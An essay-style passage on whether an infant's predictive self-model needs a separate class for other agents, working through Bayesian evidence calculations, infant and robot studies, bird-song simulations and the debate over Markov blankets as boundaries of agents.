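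All three babies presumably have a minimal self, so the hypothesis, like the target article's developmental claim, is about what that self is like. Santaguida and colleagues cite a study that recorded mothers' and infants' brain activity at the same time. Synchrony between the two changed after the mother had kept her face still and unresponsive, and partly recovered when she began to interact again. This fits their account, but it is evidence of coupling, which alone doesn't show what an infant represents. They acknowledge that fitting many findings into one framework isn't evidence for the framework, and that their proposals about learning before birth are hypotheses.

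They also state that any agent with a Markov blanket comes into generalized synchrony with its environment. If that is right, a baby synchronises with its surroundings whether or not other people are present, so synchrony can't be what gives other people a special place in the self.

Santaguida and colleagues come closer than Fotopoulou and Tsakiris to a three-way partition, because they give the mother her own part in the infant's model. But they argue that a complex organism needs a self-model to distinguish the effects of its own actions from sensations with other sources, and that distinction requires only two classes. For a fetus without a twin, the mother is the whole environment, so "other" and "everything else" are the same. There is nothing for a third class to separate her from until after birth, when the baby's surroundings also include things like a cot, a blanket and a fan.

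## When a separate class for other agents improves the model

After birth, a mother comes and goes, and any sensation that comes and goes with her may be evidence for giving her a separate class. In a simple case, we can calculate when that evidence is strong enough.

### Forty moments in a cot

In a made-up example, a baby moves in 20 of 40 moments and lies still in the other 20. It feels a touch in 18 of the moments when it moves, because its hands and feet keep brushing against things, and in 4 of those when it lies still.

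A model with one class gives touch a single unknown rate. A model with two classes gives touch one rate when the baby moves and another when it doesn't. If every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, the evidence for *k* touches in *n* moments is

1 / ((*n* + 1) × C(*n*, *k*)),

where C(*n*, *k*) counts the ways to choose *k* moments from *n*. This is because a flat prior makes every total from 0 to *n* equally likely, and divides the probability of each total equally among the orders in which the touches could come. The evidence for the baby's 40 moments is:

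- one class: 1/(41 × C(40, 22)) ≈ 2.15 × 10⁻¹³
- two classes: 1/(21 × C(20, 18)) × 1/(21 × C(20, 4)) ≈ 2.46 × 10⁻⁹

Two classes beat one by about 11,450 to 1. In log evidence the difference is 9.35 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

Now suppose that a carer stands by the cot in 5 of the 20 still moments. A model with three classes gives touch a separate rate for those five, so its classes are the baby's own movement, the carer, and everything else. Whether it beats the two-class model depends on when the four touches came:

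| Touches in 5 moments with the carer | Touches in 15 moments without | Bayes factor for three classes over two | Difference in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 212 | 5.36 |
| 3 | 1 | 7.1 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.47 | −0.76 |

If all the touches come while the carer is there, three classes are favoured by 212 to 1. If touches are equally common with and without the carer, as in the bottom row, the model without the extra class is favoured by 2.1 to 1, because the extra rate adds complexity and predicts nothing new. In the row above it, touches came in 40% of the moments with the carer and only 13% of those without, but the result is almost an exact tie because there are too few moments for a difference of that size to justify another class.

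More data would change the odds much more in the top row than in the bottom one. If the baby lay still for twice as long and the proportions stayed the same, the odds in favour of three classes in the top row would rise from 212 to 1 to about 205,000 to 1. In the bottom row, the odds against three classes would rise only from 2.1 to 1 to 2.9 to 1. A learner may therefore take much longer to reject a useless class than to find a useful one.

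If the carer never came, or never left, the two models would have the same evidence, since the baby couldn't compare times with and without the carer. An unused class leaves the evidence unchanged here only because the baby can tell whether anyone is there. If a learner had to infer this, the unused class would lower its model's evidence, as happened with the baby whose model included fevers it never had. The best partition therefore depends on the creature's world, and maximising evidence doesn't by itself favour two classes or three.

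### Labels and lamps

The example makes the baby's task easier by assuming that the baby knows when it moved and when its carer was there. But to know that its carer is there, the baby must already be able to pick her out, which is part of what a third class for other agents is supposed to achieve.

Without that knowledge, the touches alone couldn't support a third class. If the carer is present in a quarter of the still moments, chosen at random, and touches the baby in 80% of those moments, then touches come in 20% of all still moments. The pattern would be the same if nobody was there and touches came at random at that rate. To tell the two cases apart, the baby needs another signal that comes and goes with the touches, such as a voice or a smell, or touches that come in runs.

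The other problem is that the third cause in the calculation need not be a person. It could be a lamp that warms the baby instead of a carer who touches it. If the lamp is on in 5 of the 20 still moments, and the baby feels warm in four of those five and never otherwise, three classes are again favoured by 212 to 1. The model would then divide the world into the baby, the lamp and everything else, but the extra class in Friston's question is only for things that act.

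### What makes a cause an agent

The ability to interact at a distance may be a sign of an agent, and Da Costa and colleagues count this idea as core knowledge. They suggest that if two things seem to interact without touching, a learner can infer with certainty that at least one is an agent. For example, a crying baby and a father in the doorway affect each other, while a cot and a chair on opposite sides of the room don't.

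Response at a distance would be a good rule of thumb for an infant telling agents from objects, though not a certain one, because magnets also act on each other at a distance and a lamp with a motion sensor lights up when the baby kicks. Infants do seem to be sensitive to distance. Molina, Van de Walle and colleagues (2004), in *The Animate-Inanimate Distinction in Infancy*, showed infants of four and six months a person who set either another person or an object in motion. In some events the actor spoke, which is a normal way to move a person but not an object. In others the actor grasped and moved the target, which is normal for an object but not for a person. The six-month-olds looked longer at the normal actions, so they evidently distinguished the two kinds of target, although looking times don't show what they took the difference to be.

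Contingency is another clue. An object that moves only when someone talks to it is behaving like a partner in a conversation. Kominsky, Li and Carey (2022), in *Infants' Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions*, describe earlier work that tested this clue along with fur and the ability to start moving unaided. Experimenters showed eight-month-olds puppets with different combinations of the three clues, then revealed that the puppets were hollow. Infants looked longer at the hollow puppet if it had at least two of the clues, as if they had expected it to have insides.

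In their first experiment, Kominsky and colleagues showed ten-month-olds two puppets covered in fur or feathers. One moved by itself, while a hand moved the other along the same path. The infants looked longer when the self-moving puppet turned out to be hollow, so they apparently attributed the other puppet's movement to the hand.

Infants didn't make the same allowance for collisions. When one puppet ran into another and set it moving, they looked equally long at the two hollow puppets. When a plain box hit a hollow furry puppet, they looked longer at the puppet. Kominsky and colleagues conclude that ten-month-olds don't explain the struck puppet's movement by the collision, and that infants may have several separate ways of representing causes. If so, an infant's early category of agents could depend on a few clues that sometimes conflict.

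A lamp with a motion sensor could pass tests of distance and contingency, so a better criterion has to concern what causes the response. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes other agents as having their own goals and constraints and being able to intervene in the world. Goals are hidden causes, since the baby can see its father reach for a bottle but can't see that he wants it. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a criterion from Kenton and colleagues, on which an agent is a system that would behave differently if it knew that its behaviour had different effects. A father who found that picking up his baby made the crying worse would try something else, but the lamp would keep lighting up even if the light kept the baby awake.

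*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two models of a system's behaviour. The device model lists the system's response to each input, and the agent model specifies the function the system optimises. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each model from behaviour alone.

As a rough example, suppose that a bottle may stand in any of eight places, and that a device might respond to each position by going to any of the eight. Over three evenings, the bottle is in three different places and the father goes straight to it each time. If all the device's possible responses are equally likely, these are three coincidences under the device model, with a combined probability of (1/8)³, or 1 in 512. Under a model of an agent that wants the bottle, the probability is nearly 1, because one hidden goal explains all three movements. Even if wanting the bottle is only one of ten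 equally likely goals, the evidence favors the agent model by about 51 to 1.

By this measure, whether something counts as an agent depends on which description works better, so a thermostat could sometimes qualify. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes testing instead whether a system's physical workings are consistent with its having beliefs and goals and acting rationally on them. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't fully observe the state of the world.) That may be a better account of what an agent is, but a baby can't inspect the internal workings of other people, so it has to recognise agents by their behaviour.

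Adults also think of different agents, such as newborns, pets and wild animals, as having different sorts of mind. *Mental inference*, by Burger and Jara-Ettinger, therefore treats the attribution of a mind as Bayesian inference over many possible generative models. A minimal three-way partition would only have to separate things whose behaviour depends on hidden goals from things whose behaviour doesn't.

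### Reusing one's own model

A learner that can recognise other agents still has to predict what they will do. It is an agent itself and already has a model of its own movements, so it may not have to learn about the others from scratch.

In *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*, Gold and Scassellati (2007) describe a robot that compares three models for each thing it sees. The first model is for inanimate objects and assumes they move only at random. The second is for the robot's own arm and assumes it moves when its motors are running. The third is for other agents. It copies the second model but treats the motor state as hidden, because the robot can't read another agent's motors and has to infer from visible movement whether the agent is trying to move. The copy includes how likely movement is to start, continue and stop, so the robot needs no separate training on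 other people.

Copying improves a model if the other agent is similar enough. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an infant has reached for toys 20 times and touched the toy 18 times. It then watches another child reach 10 times. The infant could begin with a flat prior for the other child's success, or begin with what it learned from its own reaches:

- If the other child touches the toy 9 times, the copied prior gives about 3.5 times as much evidence as the flat one. The infant's beliefs hardly have to change, so complexity is low.
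- If the other child touches the toy twice, perhaps because it is mostly waving, the flat prior wins by about 470 to 1. The infant starts with a confident belief that is wrong.

A learner can therefore keep its model simpler by modelling others on itself, but it risks large prediction errors if they turn out to be different. Carers differ from babies in strength, skill and what they want, so a baby would do better to apply general facts about itself to them, such as that movements tend to continue once they start, than detailed ones.

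If the same hidden causes explain a learner's own reach and another agent's, inferring them doesn't show whose arm moved. Gold and Scassellati's robot can tell because it has a record of its own motor activity. A comparator uses a copy of the motor command. The humanoid robot in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) picks itself out, even among identical robots, by matching the movements it senses in its own body to the ones it sees. In each case, the learner needs some marker of self or other in addition to the shared model of action.

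### Writing one digit and seeing another

In *A Predictive Processing Model of Perception and Action for Self-Other Distinction*, Kahl and Kopp (2018) tested one such marker in a simulation. Their system uses the same stored movements to write digits and to recognise them. They trained it on ten examples of each digit in one person's handwriting, but withheld the fours.

The system has a hierarchy of levels, each of which predicts the activity of the level below. The lowest levels handle vision and the movement of the pen. The level above them stores sequences of strokes with their timing, and the top level groups similar sequences, so it can treat two ways of writing a 9 as the same digit.

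When the system writes, it compares the strokes it sees with the ones it intended, in both shape and timing, and gives the match a value between 0 and 1. It uses the match to update a running estimate of its sense of agency:

new estimate = old estimate + *K* × (match − old estimate)

If the old estimate is 0.4, the match is 0.8 and *K* is 0.5, the new estimate is 0.6. *K* equals *F*/(*F* + π), where *F* is the free energy at the level of stroke sequences and π is the precision at that level. *K* rises with *F*, so the estimate changes faster when the system is predicting badly. The estimate builds up over time, so one bad stroke won't erase it.

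Kahl and Kopp ran four scenarios:

| Scenario | Free energy for stroke sequences | Sense of agency |
|---|---|---|
| Watches a familiar digit, a 5 | Falls | Not reported |
| Watches an unfamiliar digit, a 4 | Stays high | Not reported |
| Writes a 9 and sees it | Falls, apart from one spike | Rises quickly to a high level |
| Writes a 1 but sees a 3 | Can't be brought down | Ends near 0.2 |

The spike in free energy came when the simulated pen's movement departed from the prediction. The system then switched to another way of writing a 9, and its free energy began to fall again. In the last scenario, the system received correct feedback about the pen's movement but false visual feedback. Its sense of agency rose a little at first, because a 1 and a 3 start in similar ways, and stopped rising when the lower curve of the 3 appeared.

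These results show that a system can use a shared store of actions without confusing its own actions with what it sees. But they support at most a two-way partition, between self and everything else. The simulation included no other writer, and an estimate of 0.2 indicates only that the visible strokes aren't the ones the system intended, which would also be true if the camera were faulty.

One could extend the design to three classes. Strokes that match the intended digit would count as the system's own, strokes that fit some other known digit would count as another agent's, and strokes that fit no known digit would go with everything else. This design would have put the unfamiliar 4 in the same class as a random scratch, even though a person wrote it, because the system had no stored movement that fitted it. A learner that recognises others only through its own abilities may fail to recognise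 an agent that does something the learner can't do.

The simulation also depends on an outside signal that specifies which digit to write and whether the system is writing or watching. Kahl and Kopp say that higher levels might supply this signal in a larger model. They also kept feedback about the pen's movement away from the level that estimates agency, to test whether vision was enough, and this made the system easy to fool. Learning was off and nothing in the model was random, so repeated runs would have given identical results. Kahl and Kopp acknowledge that the agency estimate could be little more than a tag on an action, though they expect it to be more useful once they connect it to a model of other people's beliefs and intentions.

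The approach assumes that a creature can predict its own body well and other agents less well. If someone else wrote the intended digit with the right shape and timing, the system would classify the writing as its own.

### Two birds and one song

In *A Duet for one*, Friston and Frith (2015) simulated a case in which the other is as predictable as the self. Two artificial birds have identical models of how song is produced. In each model, a fast process controls the pitch and loudness of chirps, and a slower one changes how the fast one behaves, which gives the song its larger pattern. Both processes are chaotic, so two songs that start almost alike soon diverge.

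Friston and Frith wanted to avoid an infinite regress. If two birds model each other, each needs a model of the other's model of it, and so on. The regress disappears if each bird assumes that all the song it hears, whoever sings it, is produced in the same way, because it then needs only one model of singing.

In the simulation, the birds took turns, one singing for two seconds while the other listened. Their songs developed independently when the birds were too far apart to hear each other. When they were within earshot, their expectations matched almost at once, and each bird could continue the song from where the other had stopped.

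Friston and Frith's simulated bird could sing only if it gave less weight to what it heard. Because it heard each sound shortly after producing it, a singing bird that listened closely to itself kept finding errors in its predictions, and its song broke down into faint, high-pitched noise. When they cut the precision of its hearing to about a seventh, it sang normally. Turning down the sensations that one's own actions cause is called sensory attenuation. It allows the same model to be used for both singing and listening, depending on how much weight the bird gives to each kind of signal.

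Friston and Frith argue that the hidden causes of the song belong to both birds, and that attenuation determines which bird is the source at any moment. In a companion paper, *Active inference, communication and hermeneutics* (2015), they describe the birds' expectations as "neither yours nor mine". A bird in this simulation predicts another agent very well without having a class for other agents, so a three-way partition won't necessarily improve the model of a creature that lives among others.

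In the companion paper, the birds could also learn. One bird began with half the other's setting for how strongly the slow process shapes the fast one, which made its song simpler. Over 32 one-second exchanges, the two settings converged and the birds came to share a fairly rich song. When the birds couldn't hear each other, both lost the ability to sing by about the 16th exchange. They learned mostly while listening, and the best explanation for the silence they heard was a bird that doesn't sing. Even the bird that seemed to be the teacher therefore needed to hear its pupil to keep its ability to sing.

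The simulations don't explain how a bird would work out whose turn it is. Friston and Frith set the two-second schedule themselves, and say that a full model would need beliefs about when to listen and when to sing. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a discussion of the textbook of that name, describes a version in which the model itself produces the turn-taking. A bird that hears the song it expects has no reason to sing. If the song stops, the silence is a prediction error, which the bird removes by singing. But the bird needs to know only whether the song is continuing. It could take turns with a recording as well as with another bird, because its model doesn't separate other agents from other sources of the same sound.

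### When others differ from oneself and from each other

The birds could share one model because they were built alike or could become alike through learning. But most animals meet others who differ from them and from one another. Friston and Frith suggest that a creature might keep several models and choose between them depending on whom it is dealing with. They then ask whether someone who did this would see themselves as the same person when speaking to different people.

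*Bayesian Filtering with Multiple Internal Models* develops the idea with songs from real zebra finches. The simulated listener has several models of song and fits each one to what it hears. It then updates each model in proportion to the probability that the model produced the song. If two models started out equally probable and one makes a phrase nine times more likely than the other does, the better model gets 90% of the update and the other gets 10%. This keeps one bird's song from distorting what the listener has learned about another's. The listener learned models with different settings.

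These models correspond to individuals rather than to a general class of other agents, and a baby's evidence could favour the same kind of model. Suppose its mother comes quickly after 9 of 10 cries and its father after 1 of 10. This evidence favours a model with a separate rate for each parent over one with a shared rate by about 320 to 1. The baby's best model might then have separate parts for the baby, its mother, its father and everything else. Adding a broader class of agents would improve the model only if the parents also shared a feature that the cot lacked, such as moving unaided or responding from across the room. The baby could then use what it knew about its parents to predict how a stranger would behave.

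## What a statistical boundary shows about selves and agents

The models of babies, birds and robots described so far all start with the learner's signals already separated from everyone else's. For example, whoever writes a model of a baby and its father knows which sensory variables belong to each. Friston and others describe this separation with a statistical boundary called a Markov blanket. They use it to define what counts as an individual thing, and sometimes to say which things behave like agents. If this worked, researchers could find an agent's boundaries from data without deciding in advance what counts as an agent.

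### Inside, outside and in between

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes a system's inside and outside statistically independent. With *i* for the internal variables, *e* for the external ones and *b* for the blanket,

p(*i*, *e* | *b*) = p(*i* | *b*) × p(*e* | *b*).

As a made-up example, suppose a cell floats in water where sugar is plentiful half the time. A receptor in its membrane is active 90% of the time when sugar is plentiful and 10% of the time when it is scarce. An enzyme inside the cell is on 80% of the time when the receptor is active and 20% of the time when it isn't. Someone who learns only that the enzyme is on can infer a 74% chance that sugar is plentiful. But someone who already knows that the receptor is active learns nothing more about sugar from the enzyme, because the chance that sugar is plentiful is 90% whether the enzyme is on or off. When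 the receptor is active, the chance that sugar is plentiful and the enzyme is on is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, as the formula requires. Sugar still affects the enzyme, but only through the receptor.

In a network of causes, the arrows show which variables make up a given variable's blanket. According to *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), these are its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. The example of the baby with a fever shows why these other causes belong in the blanket. A fever and an overheated room can both make the baby feel hot. If the baby feels hot and the room turns out to be cool, a fever becomes more likely. The fever's blanket therefore includes the state of the room, even though the room doesn't affect the fever.

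Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, divide the blanket into a sensory and an active part. Together with the inside and the outside, this gives four kinds of variable, which they illustrate with a single-celled organism:

- Internal variables describe the inside of the cell.
- Sensory variables describe the surface of its membrane.
- Active variables describe structures beneath the surface, such as the protein filaments that help a cell change shape and move.
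- External variables describe everything else, such as the sugar in the water.

External variables can directly affect sensory variables but not active or internal ones. Internal variables can directly affect active variables but not sensory or external ones. The outside world therefore affects the inside of the cell through the sensory part of the blanket, and the inside affects the world through the active part.

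The independence usually holds given the blanket's whole history, not just its present state. Suppose the enzyme builds up slowly while sugar is plentiful, and the receptor is inactive right now. A high level of enzyme is still evidence of sugar outside, so inside and outside are independent given a full record of the receptor's activity, but not given its present state alone.

### A model of the outside

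The cell's boundary separates it from the water, but its internal variables carry information about the water. For any history of the blanket, there is a most likely history of the internal variables and a probability distribution over what happened outside. Friston and colleagues pair the two and read the internal history as encoding the distribution. In the toy cell, an active receptor means that the enzyme is probably on and that there is a 90% chance of plentiful sugar. On this reading, an enzyme that is on encodes a 90% belief in plentiful sugar.

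This belief is about sugar, and nothing in the toy cell represents the membrane or the difference between the cell and the water. The cell therefore has a boundary without modelling it. The two-way and three-way partitions that Friston asked about in 2017 are divisions within a model, whereas a blanket divides the variables of the system that has the model. A creature could have a blanket even if its model put everything in one class.

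Friston and colleagues say only that the inside looks as if it is inferring the outside, because an outside observer has access to the blanket but not to what lies behind it. They also suggest that when such things live among one another, each will implicitly have beliefs about the others, which entail "a sense of others, and perhaps a sense of self". This second claim goes further than the mathematics supports. If a neighbouring cell eats some of the sugar, the enzyme will carry information about the neighbour, but the cell still won't have a class for other cells.

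### Strange particles

Since so many things have blankets, Friston and colleagues look for further properties that bring a thing closer to agency. They call anything with this four-part structure a particle, whatever its size, and narrow the field in three steps:

1. An active particle has active variables, so its inside can affect the outside. An inert particle has none, and no observer can find out whether its inside behaves like inference.
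2. A conservative particle is an active particle in which random disturbances average out, as they tend to do in large objects. It therefore responds to the world in a regular way.
3. A strange particle is a conservative particle whose active variables don't directly affect its internal variables.

A strange particle's actions affect its inside only by changing what it senses, so they are hidden causes, like the sugar in the water. The particle therefore behaves as if it infers its own actions along with the state of the world. Similarly, the action-unaware agents in the maze had to work out their moves from where they ended up.

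Friston and colleagues describe how this might apply to a fish that looks to an observer as if it is searching for food. On their account, the fish believes only that the water is carrying it along in a fortunate way that brings food to its mouth, and its muscles make this belief come true. They write that the fish "is not aware it is the agent of its actions". A strange particle can therefore infer its actions without attributing them to itself.

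A simulation in the same paper shows that such a system may need little information about who is acting. The simulated agent writes letters with a jointed arm because its model predicts that its finger will be drawn to a series of points. Friston and colleagues then gave it only the visual signals, as if it were watching someone else write. One of its internal variables responded to downstrokes but not upstrokes in both cases, with a slight delay. Like the simulated birds that shared a model of song, the agent used the same internal state for its own action and for another's.

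The definition of a strange particle also covers some very simple devices. In an idealised thermostat, the heater warms the room, the room warms the sensor and the sensor controls the switch. The heater doesn't affect the switch directly, so the thermostat seems to qualify. Friston and colleagues accept that the behaviour they describe can be trivially simple, and they mention the thermostat as a weak case. They suggest that a further kind of particle, with a deeper model that includes beliefs about its own uncertainty, might recognise itself as the author of its actions. A claim about selfhood depends on that recognition, but they don't work out the idea.

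### Finding boundaries in data

Most work on Markov blankets assumes that the boundary is already known. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, try to discover it. This is difficult because there are far too many blankets. In a system whose parts affect their neighbours, every part has a blanket at every moment, and the number of possible blankets grows very rapidly with the number of parts. In a comment on the forum post *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets*, Beck concludes that an object is defined by how its blanket behaves over time, not by the blanket alone.

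Beck and Ramstead therefore add a second principle, which is to prefer the boundaries that give the simplest description of the whole system. Their algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. It assumes a few hidden variables for the environment, a few for the boundary and a few for the object. The environment and the object can affect each other only through the boundary.
2. It gives each observed part of the system, such as a ball or a point on a fuse, one of three labels at each moment: environment, boundary or object. The label determines which hidden variables explain what that part is doing.
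3. It lets labels change over time, but a part can't go straight from object to environment. It has to pass through the boundary.
4. It estimates the labels from the hidden variables, then the hidden variables from the labels, and repeats. It also updates its estimates of how the variables affect one another.

Because the labels can change, the algorithm can follow things that move through a medium or replace their material, such as flames and living creatures. Critics had used flames as a counterexample to the whole approach. Beck and Ramstead trained the algorithm at least ten times on each system and reported the run with the highest lower bound on model evidence.

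### Four tests

The algorithm's main solutions for the first three systems were as follows:

| System | Object | Boundary | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's cradle, commonest solution | Swinging balls, on whichever side | Balls at the moment of impact | Balls that are almost still |
| Newton's cradle, second solution | Swinging balls on one side | Balls that are almost still | Swinging balls on the other side |
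| Burning fuse | Flame | Front and back of the flame | Burnt and unburnt fuse |
| Lorenz attractor | Point near the left-hand loop | Point crossing between loops | Point near the right-hand loop |

Newton's cradle is the desk toy in which a row of hanging balls passes momentum from one end to the other. Beck and Ramstead simulated five balls and began each run with up to three of them pulled aside. An older method that assumes a fixed boundary found one object, centred on the middle ball, regardless of how the balls moved. The new algorithm's two solutions match two ways people see the toy, as one pendulum that changes sides or as two groups of balls that move in turn. In the first solution, no ball belongs to the boundary most of the time, because the boundary exists only during collisions.

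For the fuse, the algorithm received temperature, fuel and oxidiser levels at 200 points along its length, in 200 simulated burns. In one burn the flame went out partway, and the object label disappeared at about the same time. But the variable that best tracked the flame's position belonged to the environment, while the flame's own internal variable mostly tracked how much heat it was releasing. Some runs settled on odd solutions, such as treating the burnt part of the fuse as the object, although these had less evidence.

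The Lorenz attractor is traced by a single point that moves around two loops and switches between them unpredictably. Because there is only one point, "object" and "environment" label the same point at different times. Beck and Ramstead suggest reading this as a single object that changes its identity when it crosses from one loop to the other.

The last system was a simulation in which particles that attract and repel one another form something like a cell. This time the algorithm could use up to 11 objects, and it found five: the initial disorder, a simple membrane, a more complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus. It therefore gave the membrane a new identity when it grew rotating arms, and the nucleus a new identity when it contracted. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane kept changing labels.

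These results are a considerable advance on fixed boundaries, but they come from small simulations. Beck and Ramstead say this version of the algorithm can't make reliable predictions, because it treats complicated effects as noise and its labels become uninformative soon after it stops receiving data.

The three labels also correspond poorly to self, other and everything else. The boundary is where object and environment meet, so it isn't a class of other agents. A flame can be an object, and in the second solution for the cradle, swapping "object" and "environment" would make no difference. An observer who applied the algorithm to a nursery might get one object for the baby and another for its father, but that partition would be in the observer's model, not the baby's.

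The cell raises another problem with finding selves this way. The algorithm groups parts that behave alike, so it may count a thing as new when its behavior changes. A baby behaves very differently when it is asleep than when it is kicking, but people don't usually think that falling asleep replaces one self with another.

### Looking for agents instead of objects

A procedure called unsupervised agent discovery uses blankets to look for agents in particular. It starts from recordings of many variables without labels, such as the inputs, memories and outputs of several simple controllers in a simulated world, all mixed together. It then takes five steps:

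1. Discard the variables that hardly ever change.
2. Sort the rest into a chosen number of clusters, putting together variables that carry a lot of information about one another.
3. Test whether each cluster has a blanket. Given the cluster's present state, its next internal state and the next state of the outside should be almost independent. The test tolerates a small amount of leftover shared information, because real boundaries leak.
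4. If the test fails, reduce the number of clusters and return to the second step.
5. Classify the variables in each cluster as sensory, active or internal, and count everything else as external to it.

The second step uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose two solar panels are each switched on half the time. If they switch independently, their mutual information is zero. If they match 90% of the time, it is about 0.53 bits. If they always match, it is 1 bit, because knowing whether one panel is on removes all uncertainty about the other.

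The procedure therefore groups panels that respond to the sun in the same way into one agent, however far apart they are. It also merges agents that interact or share resources. Two agents that affect each other only through their actions and senses can in principle each have a blanket, but they may still share enough information to fail the test as separate clusters, and the fourth step then merges them. An unrecorded common cause can have the same effect.

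The procedure might merge a mother and the baby she is rocking into one agent with two bodies, because their movements are closely linked and each responds to the other. This would show that the recordings contain too little independent movement to separate them, not that the baby's self includes its mother. The procedure also needs many samples and often misclassifies variables that rarely change, so a short recording of a newborn would be especially hard to interpret.

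One proposed extension, not yet in the software, comes closer to the question about others. Once the procedure has found two agents, an observer could test whether something in the first agent's memory helps predict the second agent's actions, beyond what the rest of the first agent's state predicts. A positive result would mean that the first agent carries information about the second but, as with the two pendulum clocks, wouldn't show that either agent represents the other as an agent.

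### Changing the world to see what responds

These methods rely only on observation. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind instead use interventions, in which an experimenter changes part of a system and observes what else changes. By their criterion, agents would act differently if they knew that their actions had different effects. Testing this requires an experimenter to change the effects of an action, give the system a chance to find out, and see whether its behaviour adapts. The test doesn't require a Markov blanket, and it would distinguish the father from the lamp with a motion sensor even if a recording showed both responding to every kick.

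Interventions can also separate things that look like one thing in a recording. If an experimenter covers one of two solar panels, that panel switches off while the other stays on. This shows that there are two panels, but neither is an agent, because a panel wouldn't switch differently if the consequences of switching changed. Once a blanket has helped identify which variables belong together, Kenton and colleagues' test can help determine whether the system they form pursues something.

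Interventions also have limits. The experimenter needs to know which variables to change, and identifying them is part of the purpose of unsupervised discovery. Some changes are also impossible or unethical to make to a human infant.

### A tool or a feature of the world?

Even when a method finds a Markov blanket, it isn't clear that the blanket is a real boundary. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues accuse Friston and others of mistaking a property of a model for a property of the system it describes. They use "Pearl blanket", after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who introduced the idea, for a property of a statistical model that researchers use to simplify their calculations. A "Friston blanket" is meant to be a real boundary between an agent and its environment. Bruineberg and colleagues accept Pearl blankets, but argue that Friston blankets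 need extra assumptions, which the success of Pearl blankets as a statistical tool can't justify.

One example Bruineberg and colleagues discuss is Friston's well-known simulation of a "primordial soup", in which drifting particles collect into a blob. Friston recorded which particles affected which others electrochemically, labelled the eight most densely connected as internal, and identified their blanket. In a picture of the blob, the blanket surrounds the internal particles like a membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that the particles also push and pull on one another mechanically, and that Friston gives no reason for leaving these forces out. The method also required the number of internal particles to be chosen in advance. Most of the forces act over short distances, so it is not surprising that the blanket was close to the internal particles.

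Their other main example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor decides to test a patient's reflex, and the hammer sets off neurons in the patient's spine, which make the leg kick. The patient can also move the leg on purpose, through a command from the brain to the same neurons. Suppose a modeller treats the brain's command as internal. The command affects the spinal neurons, so they belong to the blanket, which is the patient's boundary. The doctor's hammer also affects those neurons, so it belongs to the boundary too. If the modeller treats the spinal neurons as internal instead, the brain's command becomes part of the boundary, and by Friston's rule it counts as sensory.

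Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that the modeller first chooses what counts as inside, and the blanket follows from that choice. The blanket also depends on the model's level of detail, because a finer model would put the tendon and the muscle between the hammer and the neurons.

Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, reply that their theory distinguishes the scientist's model of the whole system from the model of the environment that the system's internal variables seem to encode. They describe the theory as a map of the part of the territory that "behaves as if it were a map". They don't have to assume that a cell literally performs inference, just as a physicist doesn't have to assume that a planet calculates its orbit.

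They also argue that their theory is equivalent to the principle of maximum entropy, under which a modeller assumes nothing beyond the known constraints. In their view, the theory therefore gives the best possible model of a system from what the modeller knows, and limits what any model of a physical system can be. They think this blurs the distinction between map and territory that the criticism relies on.

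The first reply answers one version of the charge, since someone who says "the cell behaves as if it had a model" hasn't confused the cell with their own model of it. But the reply doesn't address the hammer example, because the theory starts from a division into internal, blanket and external variables, and the dispute is over where that division comes from. The second reply has the same gap, because the best model under given constraints still depends on those constraints, and Ramstead and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of constraints determines much of the result in any real case.

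Ramstead's later co-authored work moves towards the critics' position. Beck and Ramstead write that a blanket indicates only a possible way to divide a system in two, "and nothing else", and that their labels have no special metaphysical significance. A label is good if it helps an observer predict and summarise. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which builds on their algorithm, likewise distinguishes the blanket as a formal property of a graph from its physical interpretation as a surface through which all influence must pass. This position seems the most defensible. It allows that some boundaries are better than others, because they give much simpler and more accurate descriptions, without treating every boundary as the edge of an agent.

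### From a boundary to a self

Ramstead and colleagues point out that a blanket is symmetrical. If the inside of a thing models the outside, the outside also models the inside, and they accept that the environment is then an agent too. By this reasoning, the nursery models the baby. Friston and colleagues avoid part of this result by noting that random disturbances affect the environment more than they affect a conservative particle, so only the particle appears to act with a purpose. But that difference comes from the added condition about noise, and the blanket itself can't show which side has a self because it is the same from both sides.

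Markov blankets can also nest inside one another. An observer can draw one around a single cell in a baby's ear, around the baby, or around a pregnant woman and her fetus together. All three boundaries may be useful for description, but few people would say that all three systems have a minimal self. Deciding which ones do requires some further fact, such as that one of the systems uses a single hidden cause to explain many of its sensations.

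A statistical boundary helps to explain why a newborn faces the problem that Friston describes, and its position affects what the baby has to infer. If the boundary surrounds the whole body, a fever is internal, but if it surrounds only the brain, the fever is external and the baby has to infer it from sensations, just as it has to infer the temperature of the room. Most people would still say that the fever is the baby's own. The division between self and non-self in a baby's model therefore needn't follow the boundary that makes the model necessary.

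## Whether the experience of being a self depends on a self-model

A baby's model could correctly separate self from non-self without the baby feeling like a self. Philosophers disagree about whether a model could account for that feeling. Some who work in phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience as people live through it, hold that every experience appears to someone, so a minimal self exists before anyone represents themselves or contrasts themselves with others. Others hold that people feel like selves because their brains build a model of them that they can't recognise as a model.

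### Experience as always someone's

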